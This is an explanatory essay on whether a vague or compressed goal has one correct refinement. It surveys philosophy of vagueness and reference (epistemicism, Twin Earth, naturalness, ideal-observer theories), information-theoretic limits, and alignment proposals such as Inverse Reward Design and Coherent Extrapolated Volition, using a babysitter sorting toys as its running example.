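# Refining Vague Goals: Is There One Correct Way to Make a Compressed Goal Precise?

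## What it means to refine a compressed goal

A compressed goal is one that an agent holds in less detail than the goal it stands for or came from. For example, a shopper might carry the note "get fruit" instead of a full list, or a manager might reduce a company's strategy to a sales target. The shopper's note settles familiar cases, since apples are fruit and bread is not, but it may leave others open, such as tomatoes or apricot jam. Refinement is any process that settles such open cases, whether by research, argument, a ruling from someone in authority or a coin toss.

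People disagree about whether more knowledge, more capacity or longer reflection would reveal a single correct way to fill the gaps in a compressed goal, or lead to rival goals that all fit the starting point equally well. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values), allows for both outcomes in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He says an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, has one successor in physics, where it relates energy to entropy, and another in the neuroscience of how heat feels.

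### Why an agent would hold one

Detail costs something to store, to send and to use. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, start from the observation that every biological and artificial agent has a limited ability to process information. They borrow from rate-distortion theory, the study of how far one can shorten a message before the loss does too much harm. In their model the agent picks the decision rule that maximizes

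U − λC

where U is expected utility, C is the amount of information that passes from the agent's beliefs into its choices, and λ is the price of that information. They simulated an agent with three possible actions and raised the price. While information was cheap, the agent chose each action about as often as its beliefs made that action likely to be the best. At a moderate price it dropped the worst action, then the middle one, and settled on the single action with the highest expected reward. At a very high price its choices stopped depending on its beliefs and drifted toward pure chance.

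This model limits the information that passes from beliefs to actions but leaves the reward unchanged, so it supports the idea of a compressed goal only by analogy. The analogy still seems fair, because an agent penalized for every distinction it acts on has reason to drop those that rarely change what it should do.

Goals are also compressed when one party communicates them to another. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer whose preferences are too complex to write down. The designer sends the AI a message of limited length, which might be computer code or a set of recorded human choices, and the AI builds a stand-in goal from it. The message limits how much information about the designer's preferences reaches the AI, however large the AI's memory is.

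### Coarse goals and open goals

The extension of a concept or goal is the set of things or outcomes to which it applies. Soames (2010), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, pairs it with the antiextension, the set of things to which a term does not apply. An exact term puts every object in one set or the other. Soames thinks the rules for a vague word give sufficient conditions for applying it and sufficient conditions for withholding it, but some objects meet neither.

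Compression can produce a coarse goal or a vague one. Suppose a machine has the goal "collect red objects" and a color sensor that classifies everything it scans as red or not red. This goal has an exact extension, but it is coarse. If the owner wanted ripe strawberries, the machine will also collect red bricks. Now suppose a worker has learned the goal "collect ripe fruit" from clear examples. This goal is closer to what the owner wants, but it is vague because it doesn't settle whether a half-ripe pear counts. The worker needs someone to decide about the pear, while the machine needs a different goal because its current one already classifies every object.

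In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine drew the same contrast with invented words for numbers. A number is "nice₁" if it is greater than 15 and not nice₁ if it is less than 13. The word is vague because no rule covers 13, 14 or 15. A number is "nice₃" if and only if it is greater than 15. Infinitely many numbers are nice₃, so the word is very general, but it isn't vague because its boundary is sharp.

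The numbers 13 to 15 are borderline cases of nice₁ because the word neither clearly applies to them nor clearly fails to. In ordinary language, such cases tend to draw competing verdicts, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Vagueness* notes. Whether a 180-centimeter man is "tall" is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A relative borderline case has an answer that a particular method cannot reach. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. No possible method of inquiry would settle an absolute borderline case.

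The distinction matters for refinement because more measurement or thought can settle a relative case but not an absolute one. The two are easy to confuse. For example, according to the encyclopedia, one can find a snake's tail by tracing down from the rib cage, although "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds unanswerable.

A precisification is one exact way of drawing a vague concept's boundary. It is admissible if it preserves the clear cases and the accepted links between cases. Fine gives the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. An admissible precisification can count the blob as pink or as red, but not as both, because pink and red exclude each other even where neither clearly applies.

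### Sixteen kinds of object

A babysitter's only instruction from the parents is to put the toys away. The house contains sixteen kinds of object, and twelve are easy to sort. Balls, dolls, building blocks, puzzles, toy trains and stuffed animals go in the box. Plates, knives, lamps, shoes, medicines and bills stay out. The other four are harder: a chess set, a checkers set, a model car on a display shelf and the dog's rubber bone.

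Each of the four unclear cases can go in or stay out, so 2⁴ = 16 complete extensions agree with the instruction on every clear case. Without the instruction, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort the house. The four-word instruction rules out all but 16 of these, but the 16 are still different goals.

Thinking faster does not narrow down the sixteen possibilities, because a supercomputer would produce the same list the babysitter could write by hand. Taking a vote among them fails too, since eight put the chess set in the box and eight leave it out, and the other three objects split the same way. Vidal describes the general case in *Unbiased Learner*, a slide from a university course. If a learner allows every possible grouping of its objects, then exactly half of the hypotheses that fit what it has seen will include any given unseen example and half will exclude it, so the learner cannot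 generalize.

To narrow the options further, the babysitter has to add something to the twelve verdicts, such as a link between two cases. If chess and checkers must get the same verdict, the sixteen extensions drop to eight. A preference for simple rules might reduce the number again, but the result depends on which simple rule the babysitter thinks of. "Whatever the children play with" may well put the chess set in the box, while "whatever the makers designed for children" probably leaves it out.

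Computing power does help when the goal already determines the answer. Suppose a warehouse worker has to set aside every crate with a prime serial number. Most people would struggle to check an eleven-digit number by hand, but the rule determines the answer and a computer can find it at once. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In the standard mathematical sense, the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption turns it into what the paper calls usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, adds that such processing makes existing information easier to use but creates no new information.

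By construction, the twelve verdicts contain no hidden answer about the chess set. Whether the word "toy" contains one depends on what the babysitter is trying to recover.

### Three meanings of "recovering the goal"

Refining a goal can mean recovering its source, the wishes the parents had when they gave the instruction. Perhaps they wanted the chess set put away because a toddler might swallow a pawn, and wanted nobody to touch the model car. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for AI systems with this aim. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, to which her rule assigns an arbitrary score. If the robot treats the rule as the definition of its goal, it may drive into the lava.

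"Inverse Reward Design" treats the written rule as evidence of what Alice intended. Her tests contained no lava, so a rule that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behavior, and the evidence cannot show which she intended. The robot therefore treats both as possible, and a cautious planner steers around the lava. In the paper's simulations, this clearly worked better than taking the rule literally. The robot did not find out what Alice wanted done about lava, but it identified where it was uncertain about her intent and acted cautiously there.

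The babysitter might instead ask what the word "toys" covers. If the word has an exact boundary in English, the dog's bone falls on one side of it whatever the parents had in mind, and recovery means discovering what the held goal already covers. Soames gives a reason to doubt that there is always something to discover. In his example, islanders invent the word "bluege" by pointing to some blue things as bluege and some green things as not bluege. One shade in between is the same number of barely visible steps from the nearest example on either side, and nothing on the island has that shade. Soames argues that someone who knew every relevant fact would still have no more reason to call that shade bluege than to deny that it is.

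Recovery can also mean reaching the goal the agent would endorse on reflection, with better information and more time to think. The result of this idealization may depart from both the source and the word. A babysitter who learns that the children sleep better with a doll nearby may come to want the dolls left out, although dolls are clear cases of toys. No admissible precisification of "toys" excludes dolls, so some would call this a revision of the goal. A decision can also succeed in one sense of recovery and fail in another. Leaving the model car on its shelf may be what the parents wanted, even if the car is a toy in plain English.

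### How much of the source survives

For reconstruction of the source, information theory supplies a firm limit. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Let G be the source goal, C the compressed version and R a refinement that the agent computes from C alone. The data processing inequality then states

I(G;R) ≤ I(G;C).

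Processing a compressed goal cannot produce a result that is more informative about the source than the compressed goal was. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state this rule in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* for any transformation of data, deterministic or random, so the limit applies to both clever argument and coin tosses.

Suppose that, before the instruction, all 65,536 ways of sorting the house are equally likely to match the parents' full wishes. Specifying those wishes then takes 16 bits, and the instruction gives the babysitter 12 of them. More thinking cannot raise the refined goal above 12 bits of information about the wishes, and a guess at the four open cases has a one in sixteen chance of getting them all right.

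Real wishes have patterns, which changes the numbers considerably. If nearly all parents who want puzzles put away also want chess sets put away, then the verdict on puzzles carries information about chess that careful reasoning can extract. If compression discarded only what the remaining information implies, full recovery is possible. The inequality limits how much a refinement can recover but doesn't determine how high that limit is. It also counts bits without regard to their importance, so a refinement could preserve nearly everything about Alice's wishes and still be wrong about something as important as lava.

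Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their designer. If the AI learns about the designer's true preferences only through a message of k bits, its stand-in goal can contain at most k bits of information about them. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless k is impractically large. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and optimizes perfectly, which one may well question, but the k-bit limit doesn't depend on that assumption.

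Finzi and colleagues think the inequality misleads people about what computation can achieve. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and games against itself. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determined everything it found. They propose another measure, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Similarly, an agent may discover a great deal about what its compressed goal implies, but it cannot discover what the compression left out, just as AlphaZero could not learn from self-play how a particular chess club treats latecomers.

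New evidence lifts the ceiling, because R no longer depends on C alone. If the agent also has an observation S, the limit becomes

I(G;C) + I(G;S|C),

where the second term is what S adds about the source for someone who already knows C. With all sortings equally likely, a phone call to the parents about the chess set adds one bit, and four yes-or-no answers recover the whole goal. Indirect evidence counts as well, such as a car-shaped patch in the dust on the display shelf.

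All this assumes that the parents had a complete set of wishes. If they never thought about the dog's bone, they may still answer the phone and say "leave it out", but they decide this during the call, so the babysitter hasn't recovered an earlier wish. The inequality also doesn't establish whether "toy" has an exact boundary or where reflection would lead.

### Five positions

Philosophers and AI researchers have developed five main positions on what refinement can find.

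- The goal already has an exact boundary, and borderline cases exist only because nobody knows where it runs; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view of vague words epistemicism.
- The goal covers whatever the agent would judge it to cover, or want it to cover, after ideal reflection.
- Several precisifications are equally admissible, and a claim about the goal is true only if it holds on all of them, which is the account of truth that Fine defended for vague sentences in general.
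- Refinement replaces the old concept with a more exact one for some purpose, a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, so the successor can be more or less useful without being the one correct reading.
- An agent whose old concepts come apart in a new setting (model splintering) should extend its goal in a way that keeps as much of the meaning as possible, as Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) propose in *Concept Extrapolation*, and should generate several candidates where more than one extension fits.

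## The view that the goal already has an exact boundary

The babysitter's twelve clear verdicts allow sixteen completions, but other facts may also help fix what "toy" covers. Pruss (2023) discusses a similar gap in the word "beheading", which has a plain meaning for people with one head but may or may not cover cutting one head off a two-headed person. Pruss says one possible answer is that deep facts about the language or the world decide the matter, even though no speaker ever considered such a person. If "toy" works this way, only one of the sixteen completions is correct, and refinement succeeds by finding it.

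### The argument from classical logic

Timothy Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, reduces epistemicism to the claims that a vague sentence about a borderline case is either true or false and that we cannot know which. The main argument for the view starts from the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childhood. The first premise is that a one-day-old human being is a child. The second is that anyone who is a child at n days old is still a child one day later. Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a 36,500-day-old, who is about a hundred, is a child. That conclusion is false, but the first premise is true and the reasoning is valid, so the second premise must be false. In classical logic, it follows that for some number n, a person is a child at n days old but not at n + 1. Epistemicists accept that this exact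 boundary exists.

Other philosophers avoid the boundary by changing the logic. Williamson replies that classical logic is simple and powerful, has a long record of success and fits well with theories in other fields, so giving it up needs a very good reason. He has also tried for a quicker victory, with an argument that nobody can coherently deny bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, set it out for any vague sentence. With "the chess set is a toy", it goes roughly like this:

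1. Suppose that neither "the chess set is a toy" nor its negation is true.
2. "The chess set is a toy" is true if and only if the chess set is a toy, and the negation is true if and only if it is not.
3. So it is not the case that the chess set either is or is not a toy.
4. By a standard rule of logic, the chess set is not a toy and also not not a toy, which is a contradiction.

Pelletier and Stainton think the argument begs the question at step 2. Someone who believes in a third truth value, "indeterminate", will reject the move from a sentence to the claim that the sentence is true, because if the sentence is indeterminate, the claim that it is true is false. Such a person can also reject step 1 by counting "not P" as true whenever P is false or indeterminate. One of P and "not P" is then always true, even though there are three truth values. Pelletier and Stainton conclude that denying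 bivalence is complicated but coherent.

Williamson has a broader version of the argument, which concludes that classical logic fails, the principle in step 2 fails, or vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Iacona quotes this conclusion in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, but argues that one can keep both the logic and the principle without accepting that vagueness is ignorance. The case from logic therefore looks more like a comparison of drawbacks than a proof, and epistemicism has drawbacks of its own. Pelletier and Stainton point out that if meanings keep shifting unnoticed, a word might change its meaning between the premises of an argument and its conclusion.

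### Why nobody can find the line

Wright (1995, *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*) thinks epistemicists must explain why anyone should believe that the sharp cut-offs exist and why we cannot locate them.

Critics find it incredible that rough everyday usage could draw an exact line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson answers that the meaning of a public word depends on many speakers, in a way that is as hard to predict as long-range weather. He also thinks a proposition is false if nothing makes it true, so there can be an exact line even where usage equally supports applying the word and withholding it. The middle shade in Soames's island example would then not be bluege. This answer is slightly odd, because if the islanders had coined a word for the green samples instead, the same shade would have fallen outside that word too.

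Williamson explains our ignorance by appealing to a margin for error. *The omniscient speaker puzzle* (Domosławski 2024) illustrates the reasoning with the word "rich". Suppose usage puts the boundary just low enough that Dan, who has $40,000, is rich. Usage could easily have been a little different, giving "rich" a slightly more demanding meaning that excluded Dan. Speakers would not have noticed the change and would still have said "Dan is rich", but they would have been wrong. Williamson holds that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, so the speakers' actual belief about Dan is true but is not knowledge.

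Dan has the same amount of money in both situations, which distinguishes vagueness from ordinary ignorance of the facts. Williamson makes the same point in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* with a man named Jack, whose scalp stays exactly the same while the standard for "bald" becomes slightly stricter. Measuring Dan's bank balance or Jack's hair more carefully would therefore not settle whether the vague word applies.

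A thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Sennet, which Domosławski discusses, challenges this explanation. Barney knows every use of "rich" in his community and how those uses determine the word's boundary. He wants to keep the boundary at $40,000, so whenever someone uses the word in a way that would move it, he arranges a remark that moves it back. With Barney doing this, the word's meaning could not easily have been different. Yet Jessica, who has never heard of the scheme and happens to believe that the boundary is $40,000, still doesn't seem to know that it is.

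Domosławski suggests a reply for the epistemicist. Someone who looks at a tree and correctly guesses that it has exactly 10,000 leaves does not know this, because the same way of guessing could easily have produced 10,001. Jessica's belief about the boundary is unreliable in the same way, even if the boundary cannot move. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) assume for most of the paper that the sharp cut-offs exist, but they still find Williamson's explanation of our ignorance unsatisfactory.

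### Water, gold and Twin Earth

Epistemicism puts the boundary where nobody can find it. Another tradition in the philosophy of language describes boundaries that science can find.

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and oceans has a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can distinguish it from water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam thinks visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same on both planets, but would correct themselves once they discovered that the liquid was XYZ.

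Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and habits, yet their words would have applied to different liquids. Externalism is the view that what a word applies to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. Saul Kripke argued similarly about gold. A substance might have every mark by which people recognize gold and still be something else, as iron pyrites, or fool's gold, shows. People may even be wrong about some of the marks.

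If Putnam and Kripke are right, a prospector whose goal is "bring back gold" fails if he fills his bag with pyrite, even if nobody alive can tell it from gold. A later chemist who rejects the pyrite has discovered what the goal covered all along. Externalism also allows corrections that an admissible precisification would rule out, because a nugget that everyone treated as a clear case of gold may prove not to be gold.

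### Naturalness and grue

Toys have no chemical formula, so the babysitter case needs a more general account of what fixes a boundary. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proposes that the right interpretation of a word or thought is the one that best combines fit with how people use it and the naturalness of what it picks out. Natural properties mark real similarities between things. For example, Dorr and Hawthorne say in *Naturalness* that Lewis would count being negatively charged as much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis measures a property's degree of naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties.

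Lewis argues that fit alone leaves even an agent's desires largely undetermined. He describes the agent with two functions, C for how probable the agent considers each possible world and V for how desirable the agent considers it. The pair fits if it makes sense of everything the agent would do after any evidence. Suppose the agent sees the same things and behaves the same way in two worlds, but in one of them everything out of sight is horrible. If we exchange the C and V values of the two worlds, every action that was best before is still best. The new pair therefore fits equally well, yet it may describe an agent who wants the horrible world. Observing more of the agent's behavior would not reveal the mistake.

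Something else has to exclude such readings, and Lewis thinks it is a presumption in favor of natural content. We credit people with wanting a long life, not with wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis thinks naturalness is part of what makes something the content of a desire, and he does not offer the presumption as a psychological discovery about people.

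Lewis takes his arithmetic example from Kripke. "Quaddition" gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but the answer is 5 if any of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. If a student has only done small sums, their answers fit both operations. Lewis says the student intends to add, because quadding is less natural and nothing in the student's head counts in its favor. Someone could intend to quadd, but only by thinking something extra that makes addition a bad fit.

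The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows what this presumption excludes. Something is grue if people have examined it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they have not and it is blue. Suppose that, before that date, a machine learns from a thousand examples to collect green bottles. Every example also fits the goal "collect grue bottles", but a machine with that goal would later collect blue bottles that nobody had examined before the date. "Grue" is exact, but on Lewis's account it is a worse candidate than "green" because it joins two unlike properties with a date.

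Goodman saw a complication in this answer. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and means blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Counting the words in a definition therefore only helps if one vocabulary is better than the other, and Lewis has to claim that the world itself makes it better.

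### Which of the sixteen is most natural?

All sixteen completions fit the clear cases equally well, so naturalness has to distinguish them. It can justify treating chess and checkers alike, which reduces the list to eight. A completion that treats them differently needs an exception for one board game, and that kind of extra clause also counts against quaddition. Such a completion should be rejected unless the parents had some particular thought about checkers.

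The remaining eight are harder to rank. "Things made for play" would put both board games and the dog's bone in the box and leave the model car on its shelf. "Things made for people to play with" would keep the bone out. "Things made for small children to play with" would probably keep all four out. Each of these rules is short and agrees with the twelve clear cases. The first is the shortest in English, but Lewis's measure uses perfectly natural terms, such as charge and mass, and nobody can define "play" in those terms.

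Fit includes more than the twelve verdicts. English speakers talk about dog toys, and that may favor the bone. Lewis says that there must be some give and take between fit and naturalness, but he doesn't say how to weigh them, so it is unclear how much this habit of speech should count. There may be a single winner that nobody can calculate, or there may be a tie. *Vague, So Untrue* argues that a word like "red" has many exact candidate meanings that deserve the role equally. The view that several refinements are equally admissible rests on a similar thought.

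Philosophers usually call Lewis's proposal reference magnetism, as if natural properties attracted words. They dispute whether Lewis settled on it. *Lewis on magnetism* defends the claim that it was never his considered view, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* also argues against the standard reading of him. The proposal could be right even if Lewis didn't hold it. It seems strongest at ruling out grue-like readings and much weaker at choosing among several short, sensible rules.

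### Jade and heavy water

LaPorte argues in *Natural kinds and conceptual change* that when scientists learn more about stones or liquids, they usually refine the words for them rather than discover exact boundaries the words had all along. He thinks a sentence such as "whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the language of earlier speakers, and that scientists made it true by refining the words.

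LaPorte's best-known case is jade. For centuries the Chinese prized the stone that mineralogists call nephrite. *Contra to Putnams twin earth* (2009), a blog post that draws on LaPorte's book, recounts that a large shipment of jadeite, a similar stone with an unrelated composition, reached China near the end of the eighteenth century. Chinese buyers could feel the difference and called it "new jade", but in time both stones were called jade. Metapsychology's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a review of the book, compares the buyers to Putnam's visitors on Twin Earth, because they had found a similar substance with a different inner structure. After some debate they extended the old word to it, though by Putnam's reasoning they should have refused. LaPorte thinks neither choice would have been wrong.

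The names of gemstones support the same conclusion. People once used "topaz" only for yellow stones, then extended the word to blue stones of basically the same composition. But nobody calls a sapphire a blue ruby, although both are the mineral corundum.

Heavy water raises the problem for Putnam's own example. Its hydrogen is deuterium, which has a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. Heavy water is about a tenth denser than ordinary water, freezes at nearly 4 degrees Celsius and can poison an animal that drinks little else. Whether it was water in the sense people used in 1750 depends on whether the word picked out the oxide of hydrogen in all its forms or only the oxide of ordinary light hydrogen. Both are legitimate chemical kinds, and nearly all the water anyone had encountered belonged to both. Chemists now count heavy water as a kind of water, but LaPorte sees nothing in the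 earlier use of the word that required this.

A defender of exact boundaries can reply that "jade" may have meant nephrite until the Chinese changed its meaning, so their later usage is no evidence about the earlier boundary. The phrase "new jade" gives this some support, as does Longy's remark in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that the word had all the features of a natural-kind term until the 1860s. However, Longy finds the existing accounts of jade inconsistent, including LaPorte's. An epistemicist can also reply that speakers who do not know where a boundary lies will naturally hesitate and may choose either way.

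Both replies are consistent with the history, but under either one the hidden boundary no longer explains anything the speakers did. The merchants' debate would have gone the same way without it.

Putnam later relaxed his verdict. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), he says that whether he treats the Twin Earth word "water" as differing in meaning from ours depends on why he is translating it. So externalism may not settle even the original case unless a purpose is fixed. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam needed Kripke's belief in essences to support his own intuition about Twin Earth, and that this belief is untenable given how scientists actually classify things.

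### Moral Twin Earth

Many compressed goals, such as "treat the tenants fairly" or "do what is right", use evaluative words. Some philosophers who think moral facts are natural facts have extended externalism to these words. On their view, "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word, much as contact with H₂O regulates the use of "water".

*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) summarizes an objection that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published in 1992. Suppose that on Earth the property of maximizing happiness causally regulates our use of "right". On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to guide and praise conduct, but a different property regulates the word, perhaps respect for promises. An Earthling says that breaking a certain promise is right, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not. If causal regulation fixes reference, both may be speaking truly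 about different properties, as if one were discussing H₂O and the other XYZ. Yet they seem to disagree about what to do. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation does not fix what moral words refer to.

Some defenders of the causal view distrust the intuition. Muñoz reports Janice Dowell's reply that our intuitions about the moral vocabulary of Twin English have no value as evidence. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Richard Boyd's theory, which Horgan and Timmons first attacked, was never vulnerable to the objection because Boyd also placed an epistemic condition on reference. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, also thinks the objection fails.

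A follower of Lewis can offer a different defense. If one moral property is far more natural than its rivals, both speakers could be referring to it despite living on different planets, and they would really be disagreeing. This defense assumes that such a property exists, which is a large assumption about rightness and an even larger one about tidiness or good service.

*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* applies the challenge to one person's concepts rather than to two communities, which is closer to the situation of an agent refining its own goal. If the agent's use of "fair" changes as it learns, a purely causal theory may imply that the word now refers to something else, even though the agent seems to have changed its mind about fairness.

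### What extra capacity could find

An exact extension helps an agent only if the agent can find it. On Putnam's account, the prospector can find it with better chemistry. Chemical tests give the prospector new information about the world, so they avoid the limit on how much information can be recovered by processing the compressed goal alone.

By contrast, faster reasoning about Dan's $40,000 gives no hint of where the epistemicist's boundary for "rich" lies, because the obstacle is ignorance of how usage fixes the word's meaning. Barney knows the boundary, so a speaker could in principle know what the rest of us don't. But he needs a complete record of usage and the exact rule that takes usage to a boundary, and epistemicists do not supply that rule. A larger computer with a better record would still have no clear example to check its answer against. More capacity might help, but epistemicism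 does not guarantee that it would.

The exact boundary is even harder to find if the goal is not in a public language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an account based on communal usage does not apply to a private language of thought, which may also be vague. Some epistemicists therefore argue that nothing in the world determines whether a borderline statement is true. If they are right, an agent with a goal in such a private language would have nothing to investigate to find the goal's boundary.

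If epistemicism is true, an agent that cannot find the boundary can still treat its location as an ordinary unknown. The babysitter could assign a probability to each of the sixteen completions and avoid actions that would be disastrous under any likely one, as the cautious robot did with lava. The encyclopedia describes a betting argument for such probabilities. If a person becomes old, someone who bet against each day being the day it happened must lose one of the bets.

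The philosopher of language Stephen Schiffer denies that the usual rules of probability apply to borderline cases. If Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that he is both as we are of each one alone. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, goes further and denies that our hesitation over borderline cases is uncertainty at all. On his view, someone who knew all the relevant facts about a glass two-thirds full would still not want to say whether it was "pretty full".

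An epistemicist has to accept that even an observer in ideal conditions may be unable to tell which side of the boundary a case falls on. University of Leeds' *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries* gives an example of the opposite assumption, that if someone is procrastinating, a psychologist in ideal conditions could know it. Suppose also that the person's case is borderline and that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. Then the person is not procrastinating, since otherwise the psychologist could know. But a psychologist who followed this reasoning would know the answer, which contradicts the supposition that nobody can. An epistemicist avoids the contradiction by giving up the assumption about the psychologist.

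## The view that ideal reflection fixes what the goal covers

Some philosophers think a conclusion is correct because an agent would reach it in ideal conditions. On this view, if the babysitter would put the bone in the box after learning everything relevant and thinking it through, that verdict is why the goal covers the bone. Epistemicists, by contrast, think the boundary of "toy" does not depend on what anyone would conclude, even in ideal conditions.

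On the ideal-reflection view, the verdict of ideal judges makes an answer correct. Someone who believes in an exact boundary may also consult ideal judges, but only because they are good at detecting a boundary that is already there. Most philosophers who defend the ideal-reflection view apply it to moral words or to what is good for a person, not to what a goal covers, but it carries over with little change.

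### Observers, advisors and dispositions

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth analyzed moral words in this way. On his account, calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to an encyclopedic summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, has unlimited powers of perception, has no stake in the matter and no passions about it, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid circularity, since one would otherwise have to know what is wrong before one could say what the observer knows.

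Firth's observer is not any particular person, so it is a poor guide to one family's toys. Peter Railton instead started from the person concerned. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a philosophy blog post, quotes his 1986 procedure. It gives an actual person, A, full factual knowledge and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, which produces an improved person, A+. A+ then says what he would want A to want if he were in A's position.

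Railton does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because idealizing people changes what they need. A lost walker should want a map, but his idealized counterpart, who knows every path, doesn't need one. Inferring the lost walker's needs from what his counterpart wants for himself would be an example of what philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposes a more general formula, on which our values are the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He adds that the formula leaves several questions open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The question about "we" has proved awkward because people may not respond alike. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this nonconvergence as a recurring problem that such theories need to address.

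Philosophers in this tradition also disagree about how much to idealize. Richard Brandt treated a desire as rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt includes only established facts, while Railton requires full information. Lewis requires less than Railton does. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Lewis's ideal agent needs a perfectly accurate imagination but doesn't need to know every truth.

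These theories share a structure. A procedure I takes a starting agent a and produces an idealized agent, I(a), who gives a verdict on each case c. For goals, the rule is

a's goal covers c if and only if I(a) would judge that it does.

The rule gives no verdict until someone specifies the procedure I. If the procedure gives the babysitter more information about choking hazards, the chess set probably goes in the box. If it gives her more sympathy for a father who is halfway through a game, the set may stay out. The verdict may also depend on whether she reflects for an hour or a year, and on the order in which the improvements come.

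### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated the choice of procedure as an engineering problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asks what goal to give a superintelligent AI. He proposes that the AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, but only to the extent that our wishes would then agree.

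In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B. This seems obvious because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would be almost the same person. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what program a safe AI should run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky expects that the different people Fred might become would write different programs.

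Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures of how far such an extrapolation can be trusted. Spread is how unpredictable or random the result is, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much a volition conflicts with itself. Fred's is muddled if he would complain about not getting a banana but would not want one once he had it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. He would readily agree with a short-distance volition once he heard the explanation, would need long education and argument before a medium-distance one became obvious in retrospect, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

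If spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, but never guess. He also thinks distance should weaken positive instructions much faster than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. He thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the existing cheesecakes.

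Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the same restriction, so the AI acts only where most extrapolated people would predictably want the same thing. Neither version quite defines what is good. Yudkowsky says the output would have no moral authority, and he calls his proposal an initial dynamic, meaning a first procedure good enough to find out which procedure people would rather use instead. His proposal is useful here mainly because he tries to say what an idealization would have to specify and what an agent should do when the idealization yields no clear answer.

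### Three arguments in six orders

A small example shows how order can matter even when the agent ends up with all the same information. Suppose the babysitter will hear three arguments about the chess set:

- A: people play with it.
- B: it resembles the puzzles, which go in the box.
- C: it belongs to the adults, and the other adult things in the house stay out.

She forms a view of what the chess set is from the first argument she hears, and she interprets the other two in light of it. If she hears A or B first, she decides that the set is a toy, and then takes C to show only that adults own toys too. If she hears C first, she decides that it is an adult's possession, and then takes A and B to show only that adults play as well.

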